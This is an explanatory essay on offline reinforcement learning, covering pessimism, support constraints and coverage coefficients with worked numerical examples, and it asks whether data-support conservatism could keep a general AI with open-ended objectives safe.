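# Can staying within the data keep a general AI safe? Pessimism and support constraints under open-ended objectives

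## What is data-support conservatism, and why is general AI a hard test for it?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and outcomes, with no new trials. Its central difficulty is that the program tends to choose a course of action that looks good only because the record contains little evidence about it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have dealt with this by making the program more cautious, so that it keeps to actions like those in the record or marks down actions whose results are uncertain. Data-support conservatism is the family of methods that use these two kinds of caution.

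The methods were developed on narrow tasks such as controlling a simulated robot. Whether they would also restrain a general AI is an open question in AI safety. General AI here means a model that generalises far beyond its data, chooses among an astronomical number of actions, plans over long horizons and pursues goals with no fixed set of tasks.

### Learning from a fixed record

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in a situation, receives a reward (a number that scores the result) and moves to a new situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The horizon is the number of decisions over which an action's consequences count. The value of an action is the total reward expected over that horizon if the agent takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. Designers can seldom express what people want as a number, so the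 agent often optimises a proxy reward, a learned or written score that stands in for what people want.

Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning the agent learns by trying things. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe an alternative in which the learner gets a fixed dataset. Each entry records a situation, the action someone took, the reward, and the next situation. In medicine, one of their examples, the situation is a patient's symptoms and test results, and the actions are the tests and treatments that physicians chose. No clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but treatment histories already exist. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) make a similar case for online education and recommendation systems, where the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately.

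Offline reinforcement learning aims to outperform the physicians, not just imitate them, so the learned policy must sometimes act differently than they did. The learner therefore has to estimate what would have happened under actions that nobody took in that situation. How well it can do this depends on the support and coverage of the data. The support is the set of situations and actions that the data-generating process could have produced. Coverage is the degree to which the data represent what a given policy would encounter. A drug that physicians gave to two patients in ten thousand lies within the support, but a policy that prescribes it to everyone has very poor coverage.

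### Why maximisation finds the errors

Errors in learned values cause trouble even when they are as likely to be low as high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolate this effect in a single choice among several actions whose rewards carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The natural estimate of each action's value is its average reward in the data. After n trials, the error in that average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for an action tried a hundred times and 1 for an action tried once.

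Suppose that every action is truly worth zero and that the record holds one trial of each, with standard normal noise. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of ten will be about 1.5 on average, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate is therefore selecting for error, and the error grows with the number of actions. Real records usually make this worse because they are uneven, and a poor action with very few trials can, by luck, have a higher estimate than a good action with many.

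Over a series of decisions the errors also spread. Many methods estimate value by a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but a′ comes from the new policy, so the method has to estimate the value of an action that may not appear anywhere in the data. Levine and colleagues explain that training steers the policy towards actions whose estimated values are too high, and the recursion carries the error back into the values of earlier situations.

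An online learner can correct an overrated action by taking it, receiving a disappointing reward and revising the estimate, but an offline learner never gets to try the action. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a standard algorithm learned from a fixed record of a simulated running robot. Its performance first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

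### Three options

A small example shows how caution affects a decision. An agent chooses once among three options. For each, it has an estimate of the value from its data and an interval that we assume contains the true value. The last column gives the number of trials behind each estimate, assuming that C had only one, that the rewards are equally noisy, and that interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

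| Option | Estimated value | Lower bound | Trials in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.65 | 144 |
| B | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.58 | 900 |
| C | 0.95 ± 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 |

An agent that simply maximises picks the option with the highest estimate, C, whose true value may be only 0.35. An agent that chooses by lower bounds compares 0.65, 0.58 and 0.35 and picks A. If the intervals are right, it gets at least 0.65. Jiang and Xie introduce the idea with a similar three-option example, and the rule has a formal guarantee under suitable conditions.

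The drawback of this caution is that C might be worth as much as 1.55, and the cautious agent will never find out. An online learner with low-stakes trials could sensibly go by upper bounds and try C. Jin and colleagues point out that their pessimistic penalty is the online learner's exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

The width of C's interval reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Pessimism is a response to this kind of uncertainty. A fair coin toss is uncertain in a different way, because seeing more tosses doesn't make the next one easier to predict.

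### Constraining the policy or marking down the value

Jin and colleagues sort the practical methods into two families, which can overlap. Support constraints restrict the policy by forbidding or penalising actions unlike those in the data. Pessimism changes the values the agent uses to compare options. The agent chooses by a lower bound on each option's value, which makes it less likely to pick options whose value is uncertain.

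*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning, an early support constraint. The method eliminates unseen actions by sampling candidates from a generative model of the dataset, as *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains. Conservative Q-learning, an early pessimistic method from 2020, adds a training penalty that pushes down suspiciously high values, while the ordinary training objective anchors the values of actions in the data. According to Levine and colleagues, the resulting values are a lower bound on the true values if the penalty weight is suitable.

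In the example, both families of methods choose A, but for different reasons. A support constraint might exclude any option that makes up less than one per cent of the record. That removes C, and A has a higher estimate than B. Because this rule depends only on counts, it would exclude C however high its estimate. A pessimistic agent, however, would have chosen C despite its single trial if C's estimate had been 1.30 ± 0.60, because the lower bound of 0.70 would have exceeded A's.

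Many constraints use a measure of distance instead of a cut-off. The usual one is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the old policy's, averaged over the actions the new policy would take. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the old policy turns left or right with equal probability and the new one turns left 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the new policy always turns left, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, if the old policy had turned left only once in a hundred times, and infinite if it had never turned left. KL divergence can also be used to keep an optimised policy near a base policy, which is a trusted or imitative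 policy that serves as the reference.

Staying within the support is less restrictive than staying close in KL divergence. In the three-option record, B accounts for 86 per cent of the trials and A for 14 per cent. A policy that always chooses A lies about 2 nats from the behaviour that produced the record. Under a limit of half a nat, the agent could choose A only a little more than half the time, although 144 trials show A to be the better option. Levine and colleagues give the example of data from a policy that acts uniformly at random. Such data contain every action, so the learned policy has no unfamiliar actions to avoid, but a KL constraint would still force it to remain random. They conclude that KL divergence is not in general the ideal choice and that constraining the support alone may be enough.

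### From a robot arm to a research programme

These methods are well suited to tasks like robotic grasping. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp objects by sight from about 500,000 logged attempts. In such a dataset, every action is a movement of the same kind of arm, each attempt ends after a few movements, and it is easy to see whether the arm has picked up the object. Even so, further online practice improved the policy considerably.

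An open-ended objective has no fixed list of tasks, and pursuing it requires actions nobody has taken before. For example, an agent told to run a research programme on battery materials must choose questions, write code, order supplies, negotiate for laboratory time and abandon lines of work that fail, and what it should do next depends on what it has just found. The published literature offers plenty of data, but it describes other people's projects and over-represents the ones that worked. The agent may receive no reward for months, and then only through a proxy such as a benchmark score or a reviewer's opinion.

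The number of possible actions is also far larger. A hundred-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^470 possible forms. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the messages in any record. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes a similar problem in the board game Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy. Data that covered all policies would have to grow with the number of positions, so theorists often ask only that the data cover one good policy. That seems reasonable for Go, since strong players leave records. For an unsolved research problem, data that covered a successful policy would come close to containing the solution, unless coverage can be defined by kinds of steps, such as running a control experiment, rather than by particular steps.

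### Four conditions

Data-support conservatism can make such an agent both safe and worth running only if four conditions hold. The first is that "supported" must be defined. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot whose data include one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumber. They expect that the robot could learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without new trials, even though nobody in the data made one. If that soup counts as supported because its parts are familiar, then a support constraint needs a way to tell which recombinations of familiar parts are harmless, and a research agent will recombine almost everything.

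Errors must also not outweigh value over long horizons. A constraint that permits a small departure from the data at each decision can let the agent drift into situations the data never covered, and in the worst case the resulting loss grows with the square of the horizon. This matters little for a short task such as a robot's grasp, but much more for a long one such as a research programme.

Pessimism also requires the agent to estimate its uncertainty accurately. Suppose the agent in the three-option example had put C at 0.95 ± 0.10 when the interval should have been ± 0.60. Its lower bound would have been 0.85, and the pessimistic rule would have picked C, just as plain maximisation did. The rule depends on calibration, which means that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Levine and colleagues report that calibrated estimates are very hard to obtain from large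 neural networks. They add that offline learning needs more accurate uncertainty estimates than exploration does, because an exploring agent only has to keep good behaviour among its candidates, while a cautious agent has to know how far it can trust each value.

Finally, the policy must still be useful after caution is applied. If A and B are replaced with the option of doing nothing, which has a certain value of 0.40, the lower-bound rule prefers doing nothing to C, even though C's estimate is more than twice as high. An agent whose promising actions are all new would constantly face that choice, or would keep deferring to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that decides for it. Over-caution is already a problem in far simpler systems. Levine and colleagues suggest that excessive pessimism may be one of the larger obstacles to better benchmark results, and *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement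 Learning Algorithms* reports that existing offline algorithms, trained on data from a single behaviour policy, failed to outperform that policy.

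## What does pessimism guarantee when its conditions hold?

In the three-option example, choosing by lower bounds guaranteed a value of at least 0.65. This rule also limits how much worse the agent's choice can be than an option it rejected. Most of the theory of pessimism is about this second guarantee, which extends to long sequences of decisions.

### One decision

Write r(a) for the true value of option a, r̂(a) for its estimate and b(a) for the half-width of its interval. Suppose that every interval is right, so that r̂(a) is within b(a) of r(a) for every option. The agent picks the option â with the highest lower bound, r̂(a) − b(a). Let a* be any option we might wish it had picked instead. Then:

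r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*)

= [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)

≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)

≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

The first line holds because the interval for a* contains its true value, and the second only rearranges the first. The third follows from the agent's rule, which ensures that no option has a higher lower bound than â. The last holds because the true value of â is also within its interval, and so is at least its lower bound. Subtracting r(â) from both ends gives r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a*), so the agent's loss relative to any option is at most twice that option's uncertainty.

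In the example the agent picks A. Its loss is at most 0.04 against B, whose half-width is 0.02, and at most 1.20 against C, whose half-width is 0.60. The particular numbers allow tighter limits. A certainly beats B, which is worth at most 0.62, and the agent loses at most 0.90 by passing over C, which is worth at most 1.55. A loss of 0.90 is still more than A itself may be worth. The guarantee is weaker against options with fewer trials.

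The bound does not include b(â), the uncertainty of the chosen option. For an agent that maximises the estimate, the same steps bound the loss by b(a*) + b(â). That agent picks C, so its bound against B is 0.62 instead of 0.04. Adding a thousand more options with one trial each would not change the pessimistic agent's guarantee against A or B, provided all the intervals were still correct at once.

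The intervals must be wider if all of them are to hold at once, because more intervals mean more chances for one to be wrong. With normally distributed noise, a 95 per cent interval for a single option extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A simple correction widens this to about 4.1 standard errors for a thousand options, and to fewer than 50 for 10^470 options, roughly the number of possible hundred-word messages. A huge number of options therefore doesn't make the intervals useless by itself, but a greater difficulty is that nearly all of those options have no trials in the record.

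### Many decisions

Jin and colleagues extend the result to a task with H decisions, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last decision. There it estimates the reward of each action in each situation, subtracts a penalty and picks the action with the highest score. For each earlier decision, it estimates the immediate reward plus the penalized value of the situation that follows, subtracts another penalty and again picks the action with the highest score.

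The penalty has to be what Jin and colleagues call an uncertainty quantifier. At step h, the algorithm estimates the average of the reward now plus the marked-down value it has already computed for the next situation. A function Γₕ(s, a) is an uncertainty quantifier at level ξ if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random draw of the dataset, the estimate is within Γₕ(s, a) of the true average for every situation, action and step simultaneously. Γ plays the same role here as b did in the single decision.

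If the penalty meets this definition, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · E[Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H)]

where V is the total reward a policy earns on average and E averages over the situations and actions that the comparison policy π* would meet in the real environment. With one decision this is the 2b(a*) from before. Jin and colleagues prove it for the optimal policy, and Jiang and Xie derive a version for any comparison policy.

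Suppose a task has ten decisions and the penalty is 0.02 at every step of the comparison policy's path. The loss is then at most 0.40 out of a possible 10. If the record hardly covers one of those steps, which raises its penalty to 1.50, the limit rises to 3.36.

The proof splits the loss into the amount by which the agent overestimates its own plan, the amount by which it underestimates the comparison policy, and a remainder that is zero or less because the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Without a penalty, the agent would tend to overestimate its own plan, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated. Subtracting a valid penalty at every step prevents this, so the first part adds nothing to the loss. The agent may still underestimate the comparison policy by up to 2Γ per step, since the estimate can be too low by Γ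 and the penalty subtracts another Γ.

### Covering one good policy

Theorists measure coverage with a density ratio. For a policy π, let d_π(s, a) be the share of its decisions in which it is in situation s and takes action a, and let d_D(s, a) be the share of the record made up of that pair. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

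A coefficient of 1 means that the record matches the policy exactly. In the three-option record of 1,045 trials, always choosing B has a coefficient of about 1.2, always choosing A about 7.3, and always choosing C 1,045. For the drug that physicians gave to two patients in ten thousand, a policy of prescribing it to everyone has a coefficient of 5,000. If a policy ever takes an action that the record could not contain, its coefficient is infinite. Theorists have looser definitions for learners that generalise from similar cases.

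Jiang and Xie compare two guarantees, both of which limit the loss in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the size of the record. For a method without pessimism, C is the largest coefficient of any policy the method might choose, while for a pessimistic method it is the coefficient of the comparison policy alone. If A is the comparison policy, pessimism reduces C from 1,045 to 7.3, which makes the limit twelve times smaller. The method without pessimism would need 144 times as much data to reach the same limit.

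Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage because it removes the errors on the agent's own path from the bound. A plain maximiser's loss depends on those errors, and nobody knows before seeing the data which path it will take. The only safe assumption is then that the data cover every path it could take, which is all-policy coverage.

Even perfectly designed data can fail to provide all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With ten actions and ten decisions, there are ten billion paths, and whatever the mix of data, some path has a coefficient of at least ten billion. But if one in a hundred recorded episodes follows a good path, that path's coefficient is at most 100.

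The data need not contain a complete episode of the comparison policy. Jiang and Xie consider an environment with one situation and two actions, in which a coin toss chose every recorded action. Only about one recorded episode in a million would contain a given action twenty times in a row. The policy that always takes that action still has a coefficient of 2, because half of all recorded decisions match it. A method that estimates values can use those decisions wherever they occur, as long as the description of a situation includes everything that affects what happens next.

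This also explains how a cautious agent can outperform the people who produced the record. Jin and colleagues show that only the number of times the record covers the steps on the good path matters. The rest can consist of poor decisions, and the learner doesn't need to be told which decisions those are. The guarantee improves if the record is nearly expert. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) measures coverage against the expert's policy alone and proves that, with nearly expert data, the loss of a lower-bound rule falls in proportion to 1/N instead of the usual 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. A hundredfold larger record then cuts the limit on the loss a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

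### What "optimal" means here

The strongest results concern linear models, in which a known list of d features describes each pair of situation and action, and both the expected reward and the chances of reaching each next situation are linear in those features. Here Jin and colleagues can write the penalty down:

Γₕ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ)

φ is the feature list of the pair, and Λₕ is a matrix that summarises the features in the record at step h. The square root is small when the record contains many entries whose features point the same way as φ. If every pair has a feature of its own, it reduces to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the record contains that pair at that step. The multiplier β grows with the number of features and the horizon. Jin and colleagues prove that this penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier. For neural networks, a penalty with such a proof is hard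 to obtain.

Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. They use the term "minimax optimal", which Che explains as meaning that an algorithm's guarantee for the hardest task in a class matches a limit that holds for every algorithm. To find this limit, they construct a task in which the first action leads either to a situation that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that never gives any reward. Two of the actions have different, unknown chances of reaching the good situation, and the learner has to tell from the record which is better. For any algorithm, some task of this kind makes the expected loss at least a constant times the same sum of square roots that appears in the pessimistic guarantee. The guarantee and the limit differ only by the multiplier β.

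Minimax optimality describes how well a method uses its data, so a minimax-optimal method can still have a large loss. If the data barely cover any good policy, even the best possible guarantee is weak.

Outside linear models, guarantees require both coverage and a learner that can represent the right functions. Value methods learn from their own estimates of later values, so the usual proofs require more than realizability, the assumption that the true value function is among the hypotheses the learner considers. They require Bellman completeness, which means that working back one step from any value function the learner can represent gives another function it can represent. Che reports that if a learner can represent only the values of the one covered policy, there are tasks that no algorithm can solve with a feasible amount of data. A bigger model does not always solve the problem. Jiang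 and Xie point out that enlarging the set of hypotheses can never break realizability but can break completeness, because the one-step result of each added function must also be in the set.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee compares the agent only with policies that the data cover. With single-policy coverage, Che notes, the aim is to do about as well as the covered policy rather than to approach the best possible one. A battery research agent whose data consist of mediocre projects can satisfy the bound with another mediocre project. If every covered policy does harm, the agent can satisfy the bound while doing about as much harm as the least harmful of them.

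Even among covered options, using a lower bound to choose reflects a preference that the data don't determine. Jiang and Xie show that maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret can lead to different policies, where regret is the shortfall from the best available choice. In the three-option example, the worst-case regret is 0.90 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.40 for C. An agent that minimised worst-case regret would pick C, the option with a single trial.

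Jiang and Xie describe another variant, which maximises the worst-case advantage over a reference policy. With B as the reference, A is ahead by at least 0.03 and C might be behind by as much as 0.27, so the agent picks A. The agent can always choose the reference itself, so it never does worse than the reference as long as the truth is among the possibilities it considers. For someone replacing an existing procedure, that guarantee may be more useful than closeness to an optimum.

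None of these rules excludes disasters, because they all work with averages. Suppose a task has one decision, with a reward of 0 for a disaster and 1 for ordinary success. A policy whose loss is at most 0.01 may still cause, on average, one more disaster per hundred decisions than the comparison policy. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million takes about three million trials without one, and few records of consequential decisions are that long. Because rewards must lie between 0 and 1, designers must also put disasters and everyday mistakes on the same scale, and a scale wide enough for disasters makes the differences between everyday choices tiny.

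The intervals also have a probability ξ of being wrong somewhere. Designers can make ξ small without raising the penalty much, because the penalty grows only with the square root of log(1/ξ). If ξ is 5 per cent, up to one dataset in twenty may be misleading. An agent trained on such a dataset takes the same flawed policy into every situation it meets, so its errors are not limited to one decision in twenty.

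### When the recorded rewards are wrong

Jin and colleagues assume that the data is compliant, meaning that its rewards and next situations come from the same process in which the agent's policy will be judged. They describe this assumption as minimal, and it does not require the recorded actions to have been well chosen. Compliance is a mild requirement for a robot rewarded for holding a cup, but a much stronger one when the rewards are a reviewer's opinions of research proposals.

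Suppose the three options are kinds of proposal, and A's polished style leads the reviewer to score every trial of it 0.30 too high. A's recorded average is 0.70, but its true value is 0.40. The scores for B are accurate, and B is worth 0.60. The table shows what the pessimistic rule does as trials of A accumulate, if A's recorded average stays at 0.70.

| Trials of A | Interval for A | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Choice | True value |
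|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 | B | 0.60 |
| 36 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A | 0.40 |
| 144 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.58 | A | 0.40 |
| 14,400 | 0.70 ± 0.005 | 0.695 | 0.58 | A | 0.40 |

With nine trials, caution about A happens to protect the agent from the reviewer's mistake. As evidence accumulates, the penalty shrinks and the agent switches to A, the worse option. Its loss against B is 0.20, five times the 0.04 the guarantee allows. The guarantee fails, even though its derivation is correct, because the interval for A is not an interval for A's true value.

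Statistical error comes from having a limited number of trials. It is as likely to be high as low, and it shrinks as the record grows. Systematic error goes in the same direction every time, so averaging more trials does not remove it. A penalty calculated from the number of trials accounts only for statistical error, so pessimism does not protect against a systematic error in the rewards of well-recorded actions. Offline agents do sometimes learn good behaviour from wrong rewards, but the guarantee for pessimism does not explain why.

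If the designers know that no score is off by more than 0.30, they can make the guarantee true again by widening the intervals, adding 0.30 to every half-width. But the limit on the loss against B is then 0.64, which is more than B is worth. The agent also still chooses A, because the lower bounds of A and B fall by the same amount, to 0.35 and 0.28. To mark down A and not B, the agent needs to know that the reviewer favours A in particular. It can't learn that from the scores alone, but someone could find out by having a sample of the proposals judged in a different way.

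## Does “supported by the data” still mean anything for a model that generalises?

Pessimism's guarantees compare the agent only with policies that the data cover, so they depend on what counts as covered. In the three-option record, counting trials was enough to decide this. But a general model constantly meets situations that nobody has recorded, and often handles them well, so counting trials no longer separates familiar actions from unfamiliar ones.

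Support can mean three things. In the literal sense, an action is supported if the data contains it in the same situation. A density-based definition uses the density ratio between the new policy and the data. The third definition depends on the function class, which is the set of hypotheses the learner considers. Under this definition, the new policy is supported if errors that are small on the data stay small under that policy.

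### Literal support permits nothing or everything

For the battery research agent, a situation includes the results so far, the state of the code, the stock of chemicals and the unanswered messages. No earlier project matches on all of these. A constraint that allows only actions recorded in that exact situation would therefore forbid every action, including stopping. With a penalty based on exact counts, every action has zero trials, so the agent would subtract the same amount from each estimate and choose the same action as a plain maximiser.

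The usual definition is broader, because it includes anything the data-generating process could have produced. If that process is a language model, this means every possible text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers, so it is also above zero, even for gibberish or a plan for sabotage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Under that assumption, requiring responses to stay within the support does not rule any out.

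### Density ratios explode with length

One remedy is to measure coverage in degrees, using the density ratio, but theorists who study language models usually treat a whole response as a single action, which makes the ratios enormous.

Suppose a base model writes a 200-token letter, and at each position it chooses with equal probability between two equally good words. A new policy always picks the first word. This doubles the probability of each token, so the density ratio for the whole letter is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If a guarantee limits the loss in proportion to √(C/n), where C is this ratio and n is the number of recorded letters, it becomes informative only with more than 10^60 letters. Yet the new policy's letter may be ordinary, and differ from the others only in its consistent choice of synonyms.

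Suppose someone asks the agent whether to delete the backups. The base model answers yes one time in ten and the new policy always does, so the density ratio is 10. By this measure, the letter is about 10^59 times further from the data than the deletion. Density ratios measure how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the base model's, which can have little to do with how uncertain or serious the consequences are.

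Jiang and Xie describe the same growth in importance sampling, a method that estimates a new policy's value by reweighting recorded episodes. Each episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the ratio between the new policy's probability for the recorded action and the old policy's. If a single step can have a ratio of C, an episode of H steps can have a weight of C^H. The weight stays moderate only if each ratio is within about 1/H of 1. For 200 tokens, that means raising each probability by at most half a per cent, which limits the weight to about 2.7.

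Methods that estimate values can avoid this when many paths lead to the same situation. In text, however, the situation is everything written so far, so different openings never lead to the same one. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) consider bounded ratios unlikely for reasonable comparison policies now that models write such long responses, except where a response is simply right or wrong.

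### Geometry does not help much

Another approach is to judge how familiar an example is by its position relative to the data. If a program represents each example as a list of numbers, the examples are points in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of the data is the set of all weighted averages of those points. Handling a new example looks like interpolation if the example falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

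Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 10^13 for 100 dimensions and 10^74 for 512.

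Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and his co-authors took an image classifier that represents each image by 512 numbers and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they kept only ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with twenty numbers and 1 per cent with thirty. The problem remains even if the data vary along only one underlying dimension, because a curve that winds through a high-dimensional space still has a hull with many dimensions.

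A constraint based on the hull would therefore reject nearly all the images that such classifiers handle well. It would also accept some strange images, such as the average of two training photographs, which lies inside the hull even though no camera would produce it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise.

A model can also predict well outside the sampled region. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for a suitable class of functions with very many input variables. The error follows a power law, as it does within the sampled region, but may fall more slowly. One of the paper's central results uses a method that requires knowing beforehand how unequally the function depends on its input variables. Whether an unfamiliar input is a problem depends on the kind of function the model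 is learning.

### Coverage relative to a function class

This suggests a better definition. Suppose the battery agent can put two additives, X and Y, into a cell. The benefit of each is proportional to its dose, and the benefits add up. The record holds 100 trials of X alone and 100 of Y alone, all at full dose, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Nobody has ever combined them, so a policy of combining them has an infinite coefficient under the density definition. But the agent can estimate the benefit of each additive from its own trials and add the two estimates.

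If the learner is right that the benefits add up, it can be wrong only about the benefit per dose of each additive. Write φ for the list of doses and u for the list of errors in these benefits. The prediction is then off by φᵀu, the sum of each dose times its error, and the coverage coefficient becomes:

C = max over u of E_π[(φᵀu)²] / E_D[(φᵀu)²]

The numerator averages the squared error over the new policy's actions, and the denominator averages it over the record. The coefficient is the largest factor by which the average squared error can increase from the record to the new policy. The table compares the two kinds of coefficient for policies that always take the same action.

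| Action | Trials | Density coefficient | Feature coefficient | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Y alone | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Half doses of X and Y | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0.07 |
| Full doses of X and Y | 0 | infinite | 4 | 0.14 |
| A third additive, Z | 0 | infinite | infinite | no limit |

The half-dose mixture has no trials, but the data cover it better than they cover X alone, which has a hundred, because the mixture averages two independent errors. The definition still excludes Z, since no trial gives any information about its benefit. The agent can also use the definition to decide which soups made from familiar ingredients to trust, provided that the ingredients contribute to the taste separately.

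Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to long sequences of decisions. In place of the prediction error they use the Bellman error, which is the gap between a function's value for an action and the immediate reward plus the function's discounted value one step later. The true value function has no such gap. Their coefficient is

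C = max over f in F of E_π[(f − T f)²] / E_D[(f − T f)²]

where F is the set of value functions the learner considers and T f is the reward plus the discounted value one step later. If the coefficient is small, any function that nearly satisfies the recursion on the data also nearly satisfies it wherever the new policy goes. The coefficient never exceeds the density ratio and can be far smaller. Two very different sets of situations may count as equivalent if no function in F has larger errors on one than on the other.

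Their algorithm uses this by applying pessimism to whole functions. For each candidate policy π, it keeps every function in F whose Bellman error on the record is small, and finds the lowest value that any of them gives the policy at the start of the task. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

π̂ = argmax over π of min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π)

Here F_π is the set of functions that pass the test for π, and s₀ is the starting situation. Jin and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty at every step, as though the worst case could occur at every step at once. In this version, a single function must fit the data and account for the whole path, which rules out some combinations of worst cases that can't occur together. In linear models with d features and few actions, Xie and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by a factor of about d.

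Their guarantee divides the agent's loss into a part from situations the data cover and a part from situations they don't. The second part depends on how much the functions that fit the data disagree about the uncovered situations, and it is zero if they agree. So an action can be far from anything in the data and still be a safe choice, if every function that fits the data gives the same answer about it.

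The exact algorithm is infeasible because it has to evaluate every policy pessimistically. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, but its general error bound is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of samples instead of the square root, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times.

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the same principle to models of the environment, which predict the next situation from the current one and the action. The algorithm finds the model that best fits the record, keeps every model whose predictions on the record are close to that model's, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models it kept. The guarantee needs realizability but not Bellman completeness. Uehara and Sun add that realizability is usually a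 stronger assumption for models of the environment than for value functions.

When an environment consists of separate components, each of which depends on only a few others, we can measure coverage component by component. A laboratory with ten instruments that each have ten settings has ten billion possible configurations, but only a hundred pairs of instrument and setting. A record can cover those hundred pairs reasonably well while missing nearly all the configurations. This is one way to define precisely what it means to cover kinds of steps instead of particular steps.

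### The representation has to be right

The drawback is that "covered" now depends on the learner's assumptions as well as its data. Suppose X and Y are worth 0.30 each when used alone, but react with each other and ruin the cell. The agent assumes that benefits add up, so it predicts 0.60 for full doses of both. Its lower bound, two standard errors below the prediction, is 0.32 for the mixture and 0.10 for X alone, so the pessimistic agent chooses the mixture, even though its true value is −1.00.

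No amount of the same kind of data would have prevented this. A hypothesis that includes a reaction between X and Y fits the record exactly as well as one that doesn't, because the reaction never occurs when either dose is zero.

An agent that considered reactions possible would have been more careful. If its function class allowed a reaction to change the value by up to 2 in either direction, the lower bound for the mixture would have been −1.68, and the agent would have used X or Y alone. But it would also have refused every harmless mixture. A hundred additives form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and an agent that allows each combination to react differently needs evidence about each one. Jiang and Xie point out that if the class contains every possible function, the coefficient reverts to one based on raw densities, under which the agent may not generalise at all.

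A small function class therefore makes an agent less cautious than a large one does, and the data don't show which class is right. Any learner that generalises must rule out some hypotheses without evidence, but for a pessimistic agent those exclusions also determine what it will treat as safe.

Xie and colleagues' guarantee includes a term for how badly the function class fits the truth. They define this misfit over every set of situations that a candidate policy might encounter, including those absent from the data. In the additive example the term would be large, so the theorem would still be true, but nobody could have learned from the 200 trials that the term was large.

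Uehara and Sun weaken the assumption by letting the learner discover the relevant features. They measure coverage in the environment's true features, which the learner doesn't know, although its function class has to contain them. Their bound for this case has an extra factor. This factor is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability of taking an action in a situation to the data-gathering policy's probability of taking the same action there. It is infinite if the comparison policy takes an action that the data-gathering policy never took in that situation. So when the features have to be learned, this theorem no longer gives a guarantee for the unseen mixture, even if the true features cover it.

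The condition also becomes harder to check. Xie and colleagues note that with known linear features, anyone can test whether the data extend in every feature direction. This test is impossible when the true features are unknown.

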